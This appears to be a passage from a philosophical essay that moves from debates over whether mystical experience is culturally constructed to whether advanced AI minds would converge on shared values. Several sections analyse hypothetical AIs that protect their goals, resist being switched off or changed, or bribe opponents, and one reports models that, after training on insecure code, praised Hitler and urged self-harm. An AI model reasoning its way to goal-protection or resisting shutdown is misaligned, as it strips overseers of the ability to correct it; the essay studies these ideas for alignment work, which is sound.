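Love of All Wisdom's *Mystical experience across cultures* (2022) criticizes Katz's first premise because he assumes what he ought to prove, never defines "mediated", and overlooks newborns, who have not yet learned any language. Katz later wrote of our "most brutish, infantile, and sensate levels" of experience. This suggests that experience without cultural concepts is possible, but leaves open whether an adult mystic can return to it.

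Many traditions claim to train people to do roughly that. The psychiatrist Arthur Deikman argued that meditation suspends our automatic habits of sorting and naming what we perceive. If so, it should also weaken the influence of the meditator's culture. Katz answered in 1978 that yoga replaces one kind of conditioning with another rather than removing it. The two possibilities are difficult to tell apart because the teacher who shows a student how to drop ordinary concepts usually also explains what the student will find.

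Critics also point to people who had no mystical training and whose experiences surprised them. Like Taylor's cases, these cases show that experiences can differ from what people expect. But people can have a concept without expecting to use it. Lottery winners, for example, are usually astonished even though they already knew what winning the lottery was.

Mystics who became heretics are a more serious problem for Katz's view. *Mysticism and Fatalism* discusses his 1978 chapter alongside a second essay, on the "conservative" character of mystical experience. If a tradition determined its mystics' experiences, those experiences should confirm its teachings. Yet al-Hallaj and Marguerite Porete died for claims their own authorities found intolerable. Idel adds that Islam teaches God's transcendence as firmly as Judaism does, yet some of its mystics still made extreme claims of union.

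A constructivist can reply that heretics absorbed unofficial ideas, as Eckhart did from the Neoplatonists, and this is often true. But then we can no longer predict mystics' experiences from their religion's official teaching. We would need to know everything they had read or heard, and with that much material to search, a determined scholar could find a source for almost anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia offers another argument, based on the Hindu philosophers Shankara, Ramanuja and Madhva. They relied on the same scriptures, but Shankara concluded that there is only one reality, Madhva that God and souls are separate, and Ramanuja took a position in between. Perhaps different mystical experiences led them to read the texts differently. This argument seems weak, because philosophers often disagree about texts for reasons unrelated to mysticism. The example is a stronger objection to Katz's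 second premise, because it shows how much conceptual schemes vary within a single tradition, so "the Hindu experience" may be no more uniform than "the mystical experience".

People in different traditions also share many ordinary concepts. A doctor with a headache presumably feels much the same pain as anyone else and thinks of the medical terms afterwards. Similarly, a Christian and a Buddhist might both notice first that their thoughts had stopped, and only then think of words like "grace" or "emptiness".

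The philosopher William Wainwright gave the example of two people who see a dog coming down the street, one seeing it as Jones's pet Fido and the other as a stray mutt. They describe it differently, but in one useful sense they have the same experience. This is a good reply to anyone who infers different experiences from different descriptions, but it gives no reason to think that mystics share an experience. We know there is one dog because we can look at it, whereas nobody can check in this way what two mystics have in common. Two people can also see the same dog and have quite different experiences, for example if one of them is afraid of dogs.

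Taken together, these replies make strong constructivism hard to accept as a claim about all mystics. They do little harm to the moderate form.

### Why the dispute is stuck

Everyone in the debate agrees that culture shapes mystics' reports of their experiences, and those reports are nearly all the evidence there is. Nobody can compare a report with the experience itself to see whether culture shaped the experience too.

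Experts can read the same mystical text and disagree about what it means. Dov Baer of Mezherich, an eighteenth-century Hasidic teacher, taught that a person can rise to union with God until his "existence will be annihilated". Idel thinks Dov Baer probably meant this literally. Scholem thought Dov Baer meant that people find themselves by losing themselves in God, which leaves the individual intact.

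With enough ingenuity, either side can explain any report. If a Sufi and a Hindu both speak of unity, a strong constructivist can say that the word means something different in each tradition. If they describe different things, a defender of the common core can say that they interpreted the same experience differently, as Stace said of Teresa. If both sides read reports this way, every report is about equally probable on both theories, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and collecting more reports does little to decide between them. Blum complains that scholars first settle on a theory and then interpret the mystics to fit it.

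Katz has sometimes been more cautious. *Katz (ed.), Mysticism and Philosophical Analysis* notes that in later essays he called his denial of pure experience a "working hypothesis". But in 2020 he wrote that the conditioning of mystical experience is a "fact" that "seems irrefutable", whereas a working hypothesis should be open to counterevidence.

Each side could say in advance what evidence would count against its view. Strong constructivists would have to weaken their claim if people with unrelated upbringings described the same specific feature in plain words before encountering any mystical teaching that could have suggested it. Their view should also lose some support if students who learned the same meditation technique alongside opposing doctrines gave the same plain descriptions.

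Defenders of the common core would have to weaken their claim if such students disagreed about a central feature, such as whether they remained distinct from what they experienced, and their answers followed the doctrines they had learned. Their claim would also be weaker if people who had trained seriously in two traditions said the central features of the resulting states felt different. Pike's Christian mystics, who distinguish several phases of union, already provide some evidence of this sort. Moderate constructivism is harder to test, because its defenders can accept nearly all of these results unless they say how much of an experience comes from culture.

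Neuroscientists have found different patterns of brain activity in different kinds of mystical experience and meditation, which suggests that the experiences may differ too. But brain scans can't yet replace people's own reports, because researchers still have to ask the meditators what state they were in. A shared pattern also would not prove that two people felt the same thing.

### Attempts at a middle position

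*De-Mystifying Mysticism* (2024), a review of this literature in the journal *Religions*, describes the field as at an impasse and says that most researchers have abandoned the term "mysticism". It approaches the dispute through Roy Bhaskar's philosophy of critical realism. Critical realists hold that the world exists independently of what we know about it, but that concepts and social settings always shape our knowledge of it. They distinguish between underlying structures, the events that occur, and what people observe. On this view, constructivists can be right about mystics' accounts, which belong to the level of observation, while what lies underneath remains an open question. The distinction also reveals a mistake in Penner's argument, which infers limits on what exists from limits on language.

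*De-Mystifying Mysticism* also gives up the search for a single essence, and instead treats mysticism as what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. Chess resembles football because both have opponents, and football resembles playing catch because both use a ball, but chess and catch have little in common. This is a sensible way to define mysticism, and Stace was already moving towards it when he allowed for borderline cases, but it is much less useful for arguing that mystics are right because they agree. That argument requires mystics to agree about something in particular, and experiences linked by family resemblance may have no single feature in common.

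Other attempts keep a small common element. *Similar Differences* suggests that the two sides may converge on the cognitive foundations of unusual experiences that people in any culture can have. *Mysticism Reloaded* describes scholars of Jewish, Christian and Islamic mysticism discussing a "shared moment" that each tradition expresses in "irreducibly diverse" ways. It also raises the question of how useful cross-cultural categories are if they mean little to specialists in each tradition.

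The most plausible reading of the evidence is probably that mystical experiences share a small common element and that culture contributes a great deal to them. This reading resembles both Gäb's position and moderate constructivism, and it explains why reports from distant traditions can seem alike in short quotations but different in full. The shared element would be something like the quieting of thought or the loss of ordinary distinctions, while traditions would supply most of what mystics say they learned, including whether there is a God and whether the self is real.

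## The case that advanced minds would come to share values

Nobody can yet compare the considered values of superintelligences, so people who expect such minds to agree have to argue from what would cause the agreement. Some argue that moral truths exist and that better reasoners will discover more of them. Others argue from idealisation, the idea that minds will lose most of their disagreements as they correct their factual errors and inconsistencies. Still others argue that only some values will survive selection among agents that compete, cooperate and improve themselves.

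An example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit helps to tell these routes apart. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. He knows that pain on a Tuesday will hurt just as much as on any other day, that he will be the one in pain, and that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary label.

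If the discovery route is right, a sufficiently intelligent version of this man would see that the day of the week doesn't affect how bad a pain is, and would start to care about pain on Tuesdays. Idealisation might leave him as he is, because he has no false beliefs to correct and his preferences can be consistent. Selection would probably remove him, since someone who keeps choosing to be injured on Tuesdays will tend to lose to competitors who avoid injury every day.

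### Discovery

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit claimed that people would have similar beliefs about what they have reason to do if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free of distorting influences. *Derek Parfit, On What Matters, Vol. 2* (2013), a reader's notes on the book, treats this as an empirical prediction and adds that "similar" allows for a few people to be mistaken. It also points out that Parfit can't call an influence distorting just because it leads to the wrong answer, since that would make the claim trivial. He needs distortions that people could identify without already knowing the answer, such as wishful thinking.

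According to *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018), Parfit feared that lasting disagreement among equally careful thinkers might undermine the view that anything matters. He therefore tried to show that the best versions of three rival theories agree. In Parfit's revised version of their theory, Kantians follow the principles that everyone could rationally will. Rule consequentialists follow the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Contractualists follow the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit argued that the Kantian principles are the same as the rule consequentialist ones, and very probably the same as the contractualist ones. He concluded that the three groups are "climbing the same mountain on different sides".

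The argument assumes that everyone has strong reasons to want whatever outcome is best from an impartial point of view, which a paperclip-maker might not accept. Defenders of all three theories have also complained that Parfit altered their views to make them fit. Baumann grants that the theories agree on which acts are right, but objects that they still give incompatible explanations of why. This is a problem for using Parfit's argument to predict shared final values, because two minds could approve of exactly the same acts while one wanted good outcomes for their own sake and the other wanted to act on principles that everyone could will.

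Parfit also had to address the possibility that a coherent moral outlook nobody yet holds could survive flawless reasoning and still conflict with ours. He thought this mere possibility was a much weaker challenge than actual disagreement. According to the blog post *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), his reply to critics gives no argument for this, and it is unclear what new evidence actual advocates of such an outlook would provide. The question is more pressing for AI than for people, since engineers might one day build minds that hold such an outlook. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, argues that Parfit should have taken the firmer position that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge. If so, there could be moral truths that a brilliant mind with a different psychology never finds.

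Someone who applies the discovery route to AI therefore needs a reason to think that a mind brilliant at science would also be good at ethics. Müller and Cannon (2021) offer one in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which criticises the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's two premises are the orthogonality thesis and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, to escape human control, whereas the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal.

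Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it would have to think about more than the board. It might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon argue that a program capable of these thoughts should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a mind that greatly exceeds humans in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

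This is a good argument that an advanced mind could question its goals, but it gives much less reason to think that the mind would, or that all such minds would reach the same answer. Thinking about the off switch also helps the program to win, while thinking about the unimportance of Go does not, so the line between the two sorts of thought is less arbitrary than it looks. Even if advanced minds did agree, that wouldn't necessarily be good for us. Müller and Cannon believe there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though they don't advocate this view themselves.

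In 2020, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a closer link between intelligence and ethics, suggesting that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically (quoted in Dung, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*). He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, an AI that learned enough to be generally intelligent would normally acquire moral sensitivity in the process, and engineers could not easily remove it without damaging its other abilities. Dung replies that an AI could be excellent at ethics and not care about it. Advanced minds would then still agree in their moral beliefs, which is all one can expect from the discovery route without motivational internalism.

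A related argument compares morality to mathematics. An AI that could take over the world would surely know calculus, even though it can't see or touch the truths of calculus any more than it can moral truths. A few clever creationists come close to reasoning superbly about everything except evolution, but nobody expects a superintelligence to be a creationist. On this view, we have no more reason to expect it to have a blind spot about ethics. One reply is that mistakes about calculus have consequences a mind can notice, such as rockets that miss, whereas a man who doesn't care about his suffering on future Tuesdays can remain that way without ever making a false prediction.

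The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relies on history instead in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a post he wrote in 2023 while working on safety at OpenAI. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as a few brilliant people care mostly about heroin, but he thinks it would normally take some effort to separate intelligence from sensible goals that thoroughly. He calls his view the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", a play on the orthogonality thesis, since "orthogonal" means at right angles. He thinks education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and that it contributed to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He argues that anyone who agrees can't also believe that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice.

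Aaronson also finds it odd that a paperclip-maker would master moral philosophy to deceive humans, yet never use it to question its own goal: "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." That limited point seems right. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* similarly argues that people defend the modest claim that high intelligence and bad goals can go together, then draw conclusions that need the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated.

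Aaronson's main historical test is less convincing. He describes the Second World War as a civilisation-scale test of the orthogonality thesis, and says the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better thinkers. But many of the scientists he lists were Jewish, and Nazi persecution would have driven them to the Allies whatever their moral views. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union. Even if clever humans tend to be more moral, they share a species and much of a culture, so we can't tell whether the same tendency would appear in a mind that shared neither.

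### Idealisation

Two people may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. If both learned the answer, their moral disagreement might disappear. People who expect convergence through idealisation think many moral disagreements are like this, or come from inconsistencies that the parties would fix if they noticed them.

The philosopher Michael Smith defended a strong version of the convergence claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. He expected such people to converge in their desires as well as their opinions. Hassan (2019) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* that Smith drew his evidence from history. People once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights as bitterly as they disagree about other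 things now, and argument helped to settle those disputes. Smith inferred that more argument among fully rational people would settle most of the rest.

Hassan grants for the sake of argument that moral views have become more alike. He objects that people may have changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the arguments, such as a fear of standing out. To support Smith, someone would have to study the history of each change and show that good arguments caused it.

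Smith also thought that people have been converging because they are gradually discovering moral truths that aren't obvious. The philosopher Michael Huemer says much the same about the spread of liberal values, and explains the abolition of slavery by the fact that slavery was unjust. But Smith also held that there can be moral truths only if fully rational creatures would share certain desires, so for him their agreement would be a condition of moral truth as well as evidence of it.

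Someone can believe in idealisation without believing that it makes everyone agree. In the 1980s Railton argued that what is good for a person is, roughly, what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. He described a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew more, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. This is a plausible account of how knowledge can correct a desire. But the corrected desire still depends on the traveller's body and circumstances, so a very different creature with equally good information might want something else.

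Better understanding can also change the concepts in which people express their values. Suppose Parfit's argument convinces an egoist, who cares only about his own future, that being the same person over time is a matter of degree. He may start to care somewhat about anyone who is partly him, which moves him a little closer to people who care about everyone. But better concepts can also divide people who used to agree. Suppose two people who object to coercion both come to see the mind as a group of competing parts. Without either making an obvious mistake, one may now object to a guilty conscience coercing the rest of the mind, while the other still objects only to coercion between people.

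Idealisation predicts the most agreement among minds that already want similar things and disagree because of errors. Many human disputes are probably like this. What idealisation predicts for two AIs that never wanted similar things is much less clear.

### Selection

The 2026 LessWrong essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that an AI which keeps reflecting and improving itself should not be expected to stay attached to a crude goal left over from its training. It argues that when agents compete in complicated environments, those whose goals directly favour intelligence, open options and a better understanding of the world will have an advantage. The argument does not depend on moral truths or ideal reasoning, and the essay accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible.

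The argument is that some goals take continual work to maintain. A paperclip-maker has to learn enough physics and economics to beat its rivals, and as its picture of the world changes, it has to keep working out what still counts as a paperclip. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more useful. A rival that simply wants to become more capable avoids this extra work. Over time, selection would leave agents that value for their own sake the things agents first pursued as means, so instrumental convergence would lead to agreement about final values.

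The obvious reply is that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could pursue intelligence just as hard while it had competitors, and make paperclips afterwards. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't easily distinguish an agent that wants intelligence for its own sake from one that wants it only until its competitors are gone. The essay answers that systems also have to keep their motives stable through reflection and surprises, which is harder with a crude goal. This may be true, but remembering what a paperclip is might take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources.

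The essay offers humans as weak evidence for convergence. Evolution gave us drives for status and exploration that once helped our ancestors survive, and those drives now lead people to build particle colliders and study abstract mathematics. This suggests that intelligence can direct an inherited drive toward goals far from its original one. It doesn't show that creatures with different initial drives would come to pursue the same goals, because all humans began with much the same drives.

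One early winner could also end the competition before selection had taken full effect. The essay calls this "the real crux", but argues that even a mind without rivals would have to keep thinking hard to prevent new ones. A different objection is that selection may not favour intelligence at all. Ants are very successful, and selection among cheap, fast-copying AIs might likewise favour many simple agents over a few clever ones.

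Unusually for this debate, the essay lists observations that would count against it, such as AI systems that keep their literal training targets as their understanding of the world changes, or agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents that aim at intelligence in complex environments. If its prediction is right, advanced minds will share a desire for more intelligence, which most people would not recognise as a morality, and they might not care whether humans survive.

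### Agreement among unlike minds as evidence

If selection produced the agreement, we would learn from it which values help their holders last. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because those shapes move well through water, but that doesn't make the shapes correct. If idealisation produced the agreement, the minds may have wanted similar things all along. Their agreement would be evidence of moral facts independent of them only if they agreed because they had discovered those facts. The philosopher Bernard Williams drew a similar contrast between ethics and science. He thought that people might well come to agree about ethics, but not because they were guided by how things actually are, as scientists would be.

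The argument from agreement is meant for cases where an observer knows that the minds agreed but not why. According to this argument, very different minds are more likely to agree about morality if there are moral facts than if there are none, so their agreement should make us more confident both that moral facts exist and that the minds have found some of them.

Suppose engineers build several AI philosophers by quite different methods, and all of them conclude that eating animals is wrong. If they all rejected utilitarianism and agreed on nothing else, that would also be some evidence, because it would suggest there is something to be wrong about. Or suppose researchers simulate the brain of an octopus, which is much less centralised than ours, and scale up its abilities to human level or beyond. They do the same for other animals and find that all of them have similar moral intuitions.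 If AIs share these intuitions too, carbon-based biology becomes a less likely explanation for the agreement. Nobody is close to doing this. Researchers have mapped all 139,255 neurons in the brain of an adult fruit fly, but they can't yet simulate it realistically.

A careful proponent of this argument concedes that a shared bias might explain the agreement. AIs and humans might agree because the AIs learned from human data, animals might agree because they all evolved, and all of them might agree because habits such as cooperation are useful for almost any goal. The proponent claims only that there is some chance these causes don't fully explain the agreement, and that we should therefore become somewhat more confident that moral facts exist. The argument requires a likelihood ratio above 1, but it doesn't establish how far above.

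The argument also assumes that many kinds of mind can discover moral facts, since otherwise those facts wouldn't make agreement more likely. *An Alternative to Relativism* describes a position called divergentism, which holds that moral beliefs can be true for everyone even though thinkers with no cognitive shortcomings might disagree about them. If divergentism is right, moral facts may do little to make agreement more likely. So agreement is evidence for moral facts that many kinds of mind can discover, but has less bearing on whether other kinds of moral facts exist.

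Some people think present AI systems already provide evidence of this kind. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* reports that Davidad, a researcher known for an ambitious plan to make AI safe, has changed his mind. He now thinks current models are learning a "natural abstraction of the Good" and would become better still if they improved themselves.

In a 2025 experiment, Owain Evans and others trained language models to write insecure code. The models then began to praise Hitler and urge users to kill themselves, although nobody had trained them to do either. Aaronson, in *The Evil Vector*, takes this to suggest that the models represent many kinds of good and bad behaviour along a single scale. But he thinks it would be an overstatement to call this evidence for moral realism, because the models presumably learned what people generally regard as good and evil from their training text. Learning it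 that way would be a very direct case of shared framing.

A further objection to the hypothetical experiments is that someone who can design minds can presumably make them believe any ethical theory, so whether the minds agree will depend on which ones the designer chooses to build. The proponent can accept much of this and answer that designers don't have to use that power. They could start from existing animals and only add neural capacity, or simulate millions of generations and let the minds evolve. Agreement would be weak evidence if the designers had not tried to keep their own views out, and stronger if they had.

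These precautions would help, but simulated evolution would add pressures of its own. If anyone in a simulation can have a large family, for instance, creatures that want as many children as possible might eventually fill the population. If creatures in several such simulations all came to value large families, their agreement would reflect the conditions the designers had chosen.

It might also be better to look at the minds' arguments than to count how many agree. If an AI philosopher found a convincing proof that cruelty is wrong, people could assess the proof, and agreement among other AIs would add little. If the proof were too hard for humans to follow, perhaps they could defer to AI philosophers, just as people reasonably believe that vaccines work because most scientists do, without reading the research. But scientists have earned that trust partly by making predictions that other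 people could check, and it is hard to see how an AI could build a similar record in ethics while humans still disagree about which answers are right.

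## The case that advanced minds would keep different values

Most doubts about convergence start with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent mind could have almost any final values. The thesis does not predict that advanced minds will disagree, because a mind could still give up its values after enough thought. Sceptics therefore also need to explain why a mind would keep the values it started with, or why reflection would not lead different minds to the same values.

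### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. His claim is about which minds are logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. He also allows exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

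This narrow definition of intelligence lets Bostrom avoid several disputes in moral philosophy. Parfit thought the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning. He treats moral realism the same way. Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a superb planner might lack the faculty for understanding them.

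The thesis avoids these disputes by being quite modest, but Bostrom also makes a claim about what is likely. He thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That was reasonable in 2012, but engineers now begin by training models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a mind with one simple goal may no longer be the easiest kind to make.

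Bostrom also warns against judging the range of possible minds by the range of human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical relative to how much minds could differ. We can therefore infer little from agreement between two such people about what a very different mind would value.

### Why a mind might protect its goals

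Müller and Cannon argued that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals. Dung agrees that it could, but thinks it would usually have no motive to change them. Suppose a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips considers pursuing what is morally right instead. It will judge the change by how many paperclips would result. Pursuing morality would probably produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. In a summary of his paper, Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. Given that goal, switching loyalty would be bad, because you might end up playing for the other side.

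The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström whether such an intelligent machine could rise above its narrow standard and use a more fundamental one. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal, as he recounts in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. Häggström later admits that this answer is a little circular, because it assumes that minds can have stable final goals, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

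A mind's goal can sometimes give it reason to abandon that goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip-maker and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, but promises to maintain a heap of a hundred million billion paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip-maker obeys because that leaves more paperclips in existence.

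Bostrom gives a less exotic case. An agent that loses good deals because nobody trusts it may make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. This matters for the convergence claim because agents with very different goals could all have this reason to start valuing honesty for its own sake.

Humans change their final goals without anyone threatening them. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Dung replies that our true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, or that humans and AIs may differ. The first reply is hard to reconcile with people who starve themselves for a cause. The second may be right, but it makes the argument depend on how engineers build the AI.

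*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the goal-protection argument itself, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the next day she leaves the wall half painted. According to the paper, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it, because by the second day she no longer wants a blue wall.

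A critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue and chooses something that will prevent it. This seems right. The argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* fits better with an agent that judges each day by the goals it will have that day. But a commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals immediately. One of the paper's authors replied to critics that the claim is narrow, and that a superintelligence might preserve its goals for other reasons.

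### Minds without fixed goals

A bigger difficulty for Dung is that real AI systems may not have a definite final goal to protect. He relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get more of a numerical reward. Engineers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, including a video game score, and some systems have learned to collect points by going in circles instead of playing properly. Dung takes this as some evidence that a system's skill and its goals are independent.

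Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire the broad abilities of a superintelligence from just any reward, and whether systems trained in other ways have final goals at all. He mentions Butlin's argument that systems that learn only by imitating examples cannot have goals. Even with reinforcement learning, the goals a system ends up with may differ from what its engineers rewarded.

If an advanced mind has many vague and conflicting inclinations, it has no single standard by which to reject a change to its values. Häggström thinks people are in roughly this position. They try out different aims because they don't clearly know what their final goals are, or perhaps because they have none. He regards this as a human confusion that a paperclip-maker would not share, but the same confusion may describe a trained AI quite well. Reflection could change such a mind's values a great deal, but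 this would support the convergence claim only if reflection led different minds to the same values.

### Free parameters

In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced minds probably wouldn't converge on the same values, at least if there are no moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Their main reason is that ethics has many "free parameters", choices that a general moral theory leaves open.

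Suppose two minds accept hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. They could still disagree about which experiences are best. Computers might support a vast range of experiences that no human has ever had. One mind might want to fill the galaxies with calm contentment, and the other with an ecstasy we have no word for. The essay compares relying on shared human preferences to settle this to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

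The two minds must also agree on which brains or other physical structures produce the most wellbeing from the available resources. This question may be easier to settle than which experience to produce. If both minds want the same experience and accept the same theory of consciousness, finding the way to produce it with the fewest resources is largely an engineering problem. But if there are no moral facts, there may be no correct answer about which experience to choose.

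Minds that reject utilitarianism face further choices, such as whether anything besides wellbeing matters, how much of one good is worth giving up for another, and whether each extra unit of a good counts for less than the one before.

Idealisation also involves free choices. A mind has to decide how much weight to give its intuitions when they conflict with a simpler theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to move from its present values. It may not even care much about being consistent. People who doubt that there are objective moral facts will usually doubt, for the same reasons, that there is one correct way to reflect.

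How much these differences matter depends on how each mind rates the other's favourite future. If the first mind thinks contentment is only slightly better than ecstasy, it will regard a universe full of ecstasy as nearly ideal, and the two minds will agree for most purposes. Forethought holds that only a narrow range of futures would be very good, so it expects each mind to think the other has wasted most of the universe. Someone who rejects that premise can accept that there are many free parameters and still expect a lot of agreement. A moral realist can also say that the parameters have correct settings. Forethought accepts that realism makes agreement in belief more likely, but adds that people might not want to act on the correct view.

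### Reflection as a long walk

Forethought suggests that more reflection could increase moral disagreement, although many people hope it will reduce it. Two people who start in the same place will still be close together after each walks ten metres, whatever their directions, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so the agreement we see now may exist only because they haven't yet reflected enough to diverge.

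Technology could widen disagreements about what is valuable. People who value only pleasure and people who value only satisfied preferences both favour good health now. But with enough control over minds, the first group might aim for a state of bliss that contains hardly any preferences, which the second group could regard as nearly worthless. People might also alter their own minds in different ways, or rely on AI advisers that were trained differently. Superintelligent advice would not necessarily resolve these disagreements, because people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now.

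The comparison assumes that nothing guides the walkers. If they were all climbing Parfit's mountain, they would get closer together as they went up. So the image illustrates what would happen without a common guide, but it isn't evidence that no such guide exists.

Computer simulations give some evidence about whether consistency could be that guide. Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten agents doing this. Each agent had a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and intuitions about some of them. When an intuition conflicted with the rule, the agent could ignore the intuition, postpone the case or change the rule.

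Groups that began with different rules ended up with close to ten different equilibria on average, with almost no agreement. Even agents that began with the same rule tended to diverge, especially if they had many intuitions. They converged well only when they shared much more, including their habits of deliberation, their ranking of which features mattered most and the order in which they considered the cases.

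Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, got a more mixed result from a different model. Its agents accepted or rejected seven sentences connected by randomly generated arguments. They looked for a simple theory that fitted their views, while trying to stay close to their initial views. In 2,444 pairs, each agent reached a single equilibrium, but only 648 of those pairs reached the same one. Reflection often brought agents closer, though, and in a larger sample the share of pairs with logically compatible views rose from 7% to 31%.

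Freivogel also ran the model from every possible starting point. In a typical case, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they produced only 22 different sets of views. Yet for each of the seven sentences, at least one set included it and another included its negation.

The agents in both models had no moral facts to discover, so the results don't count against moral realism. They do suggest that making views consistent rules out many positions but still leaves more than one, which is a problem for anyone who expects idealisation alone to produce convergence. The simulated agents also never talked to each other. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real communities probably reach agreement partly through such interaction. If so, agreement in those communities would be weaker evidence of independent discovery.

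### The axiom of rational convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, question the assumption of convergence. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025), they argue that much work on AI alignment rests on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This axiom holds that rational agents would end up with the same beliefs and values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability and were free from bias and coercion. One of their examples is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were.

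Leibo and colleagues compare the convergence axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Mathematicians can replace Euclid's axiom and get a different but equally consistent geometry, such as that of a sphere. They think people working on AI can likewise drop the convergence axiom and treat moral disagreement as permanent.

Instead of convergence, they adopt an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt". The pieces are communities with different values, and courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold them together without requiring them to agree. For example, someone who loses a court case may think the ruling is wrong but obey it because they accept the court's authority.

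For AI, this means giving up the search for one correct set of values. Leibo and colleagues want each community to shape the AI systems it uses, within broader limits. A comedy-writing assistant might make a mildly offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant.

Critics of the convergence claim cite rival ideas of fairness as evidence that disagreement lasts. Some people think fairness requires equal shares, while others think need, effort or social rank should decide. The critics also mention that Christianity teaches that each person has a soul and Buddhism denies it. They say such disagreements survive education, information and time to think. But nobody has ever had anything like the time and reasoning ability that the axiom describes, so this is only weak evidence about what superintelligences would do.

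The paper makes a better argument based on how people learn norms. Communities punish people for breaking arbitrary rules as well as rules that cooperation depends on. Someone who grows up with both kinds may be unable to tell them apart. An AI that learned its ethics from one culture could likewise mistake local customs for universal truths.

The comparison with geometry shows that a theory of AI ethics without convergence can be consistent, but not that minds will disagree. Several geometries are consistent, and we have to measure a surface to find out which one describes it. Leibo and colleagues largely accept this, since they call for empirical study of whether human conversation leads towards truth. Their paper therefore gives a good reason not to rely on convergence when planning for AI, but a much weaker reason to think that it won't happen.

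### Partial convergence

Someone who expects convergence can accept most of these arguments and still make a smaller claim, that many kinds of advanced mind might agree on a limited set of moral questions and disagree about the rest.

Häggström, building on a suggestion by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a mind's goals as following a path through the space of all possible goals. The orthogonality thesis suggests that a path could end almost anywhere. If there is one true morality that every sufficiently intelligent mind discovers and obeys, all the paths end at the same point. But there could be a moderate number of end points, like the 22 sets of views in Freivogel's model. People working on alignment would then have to learn which end points are good and start an AI close enough to a good one.

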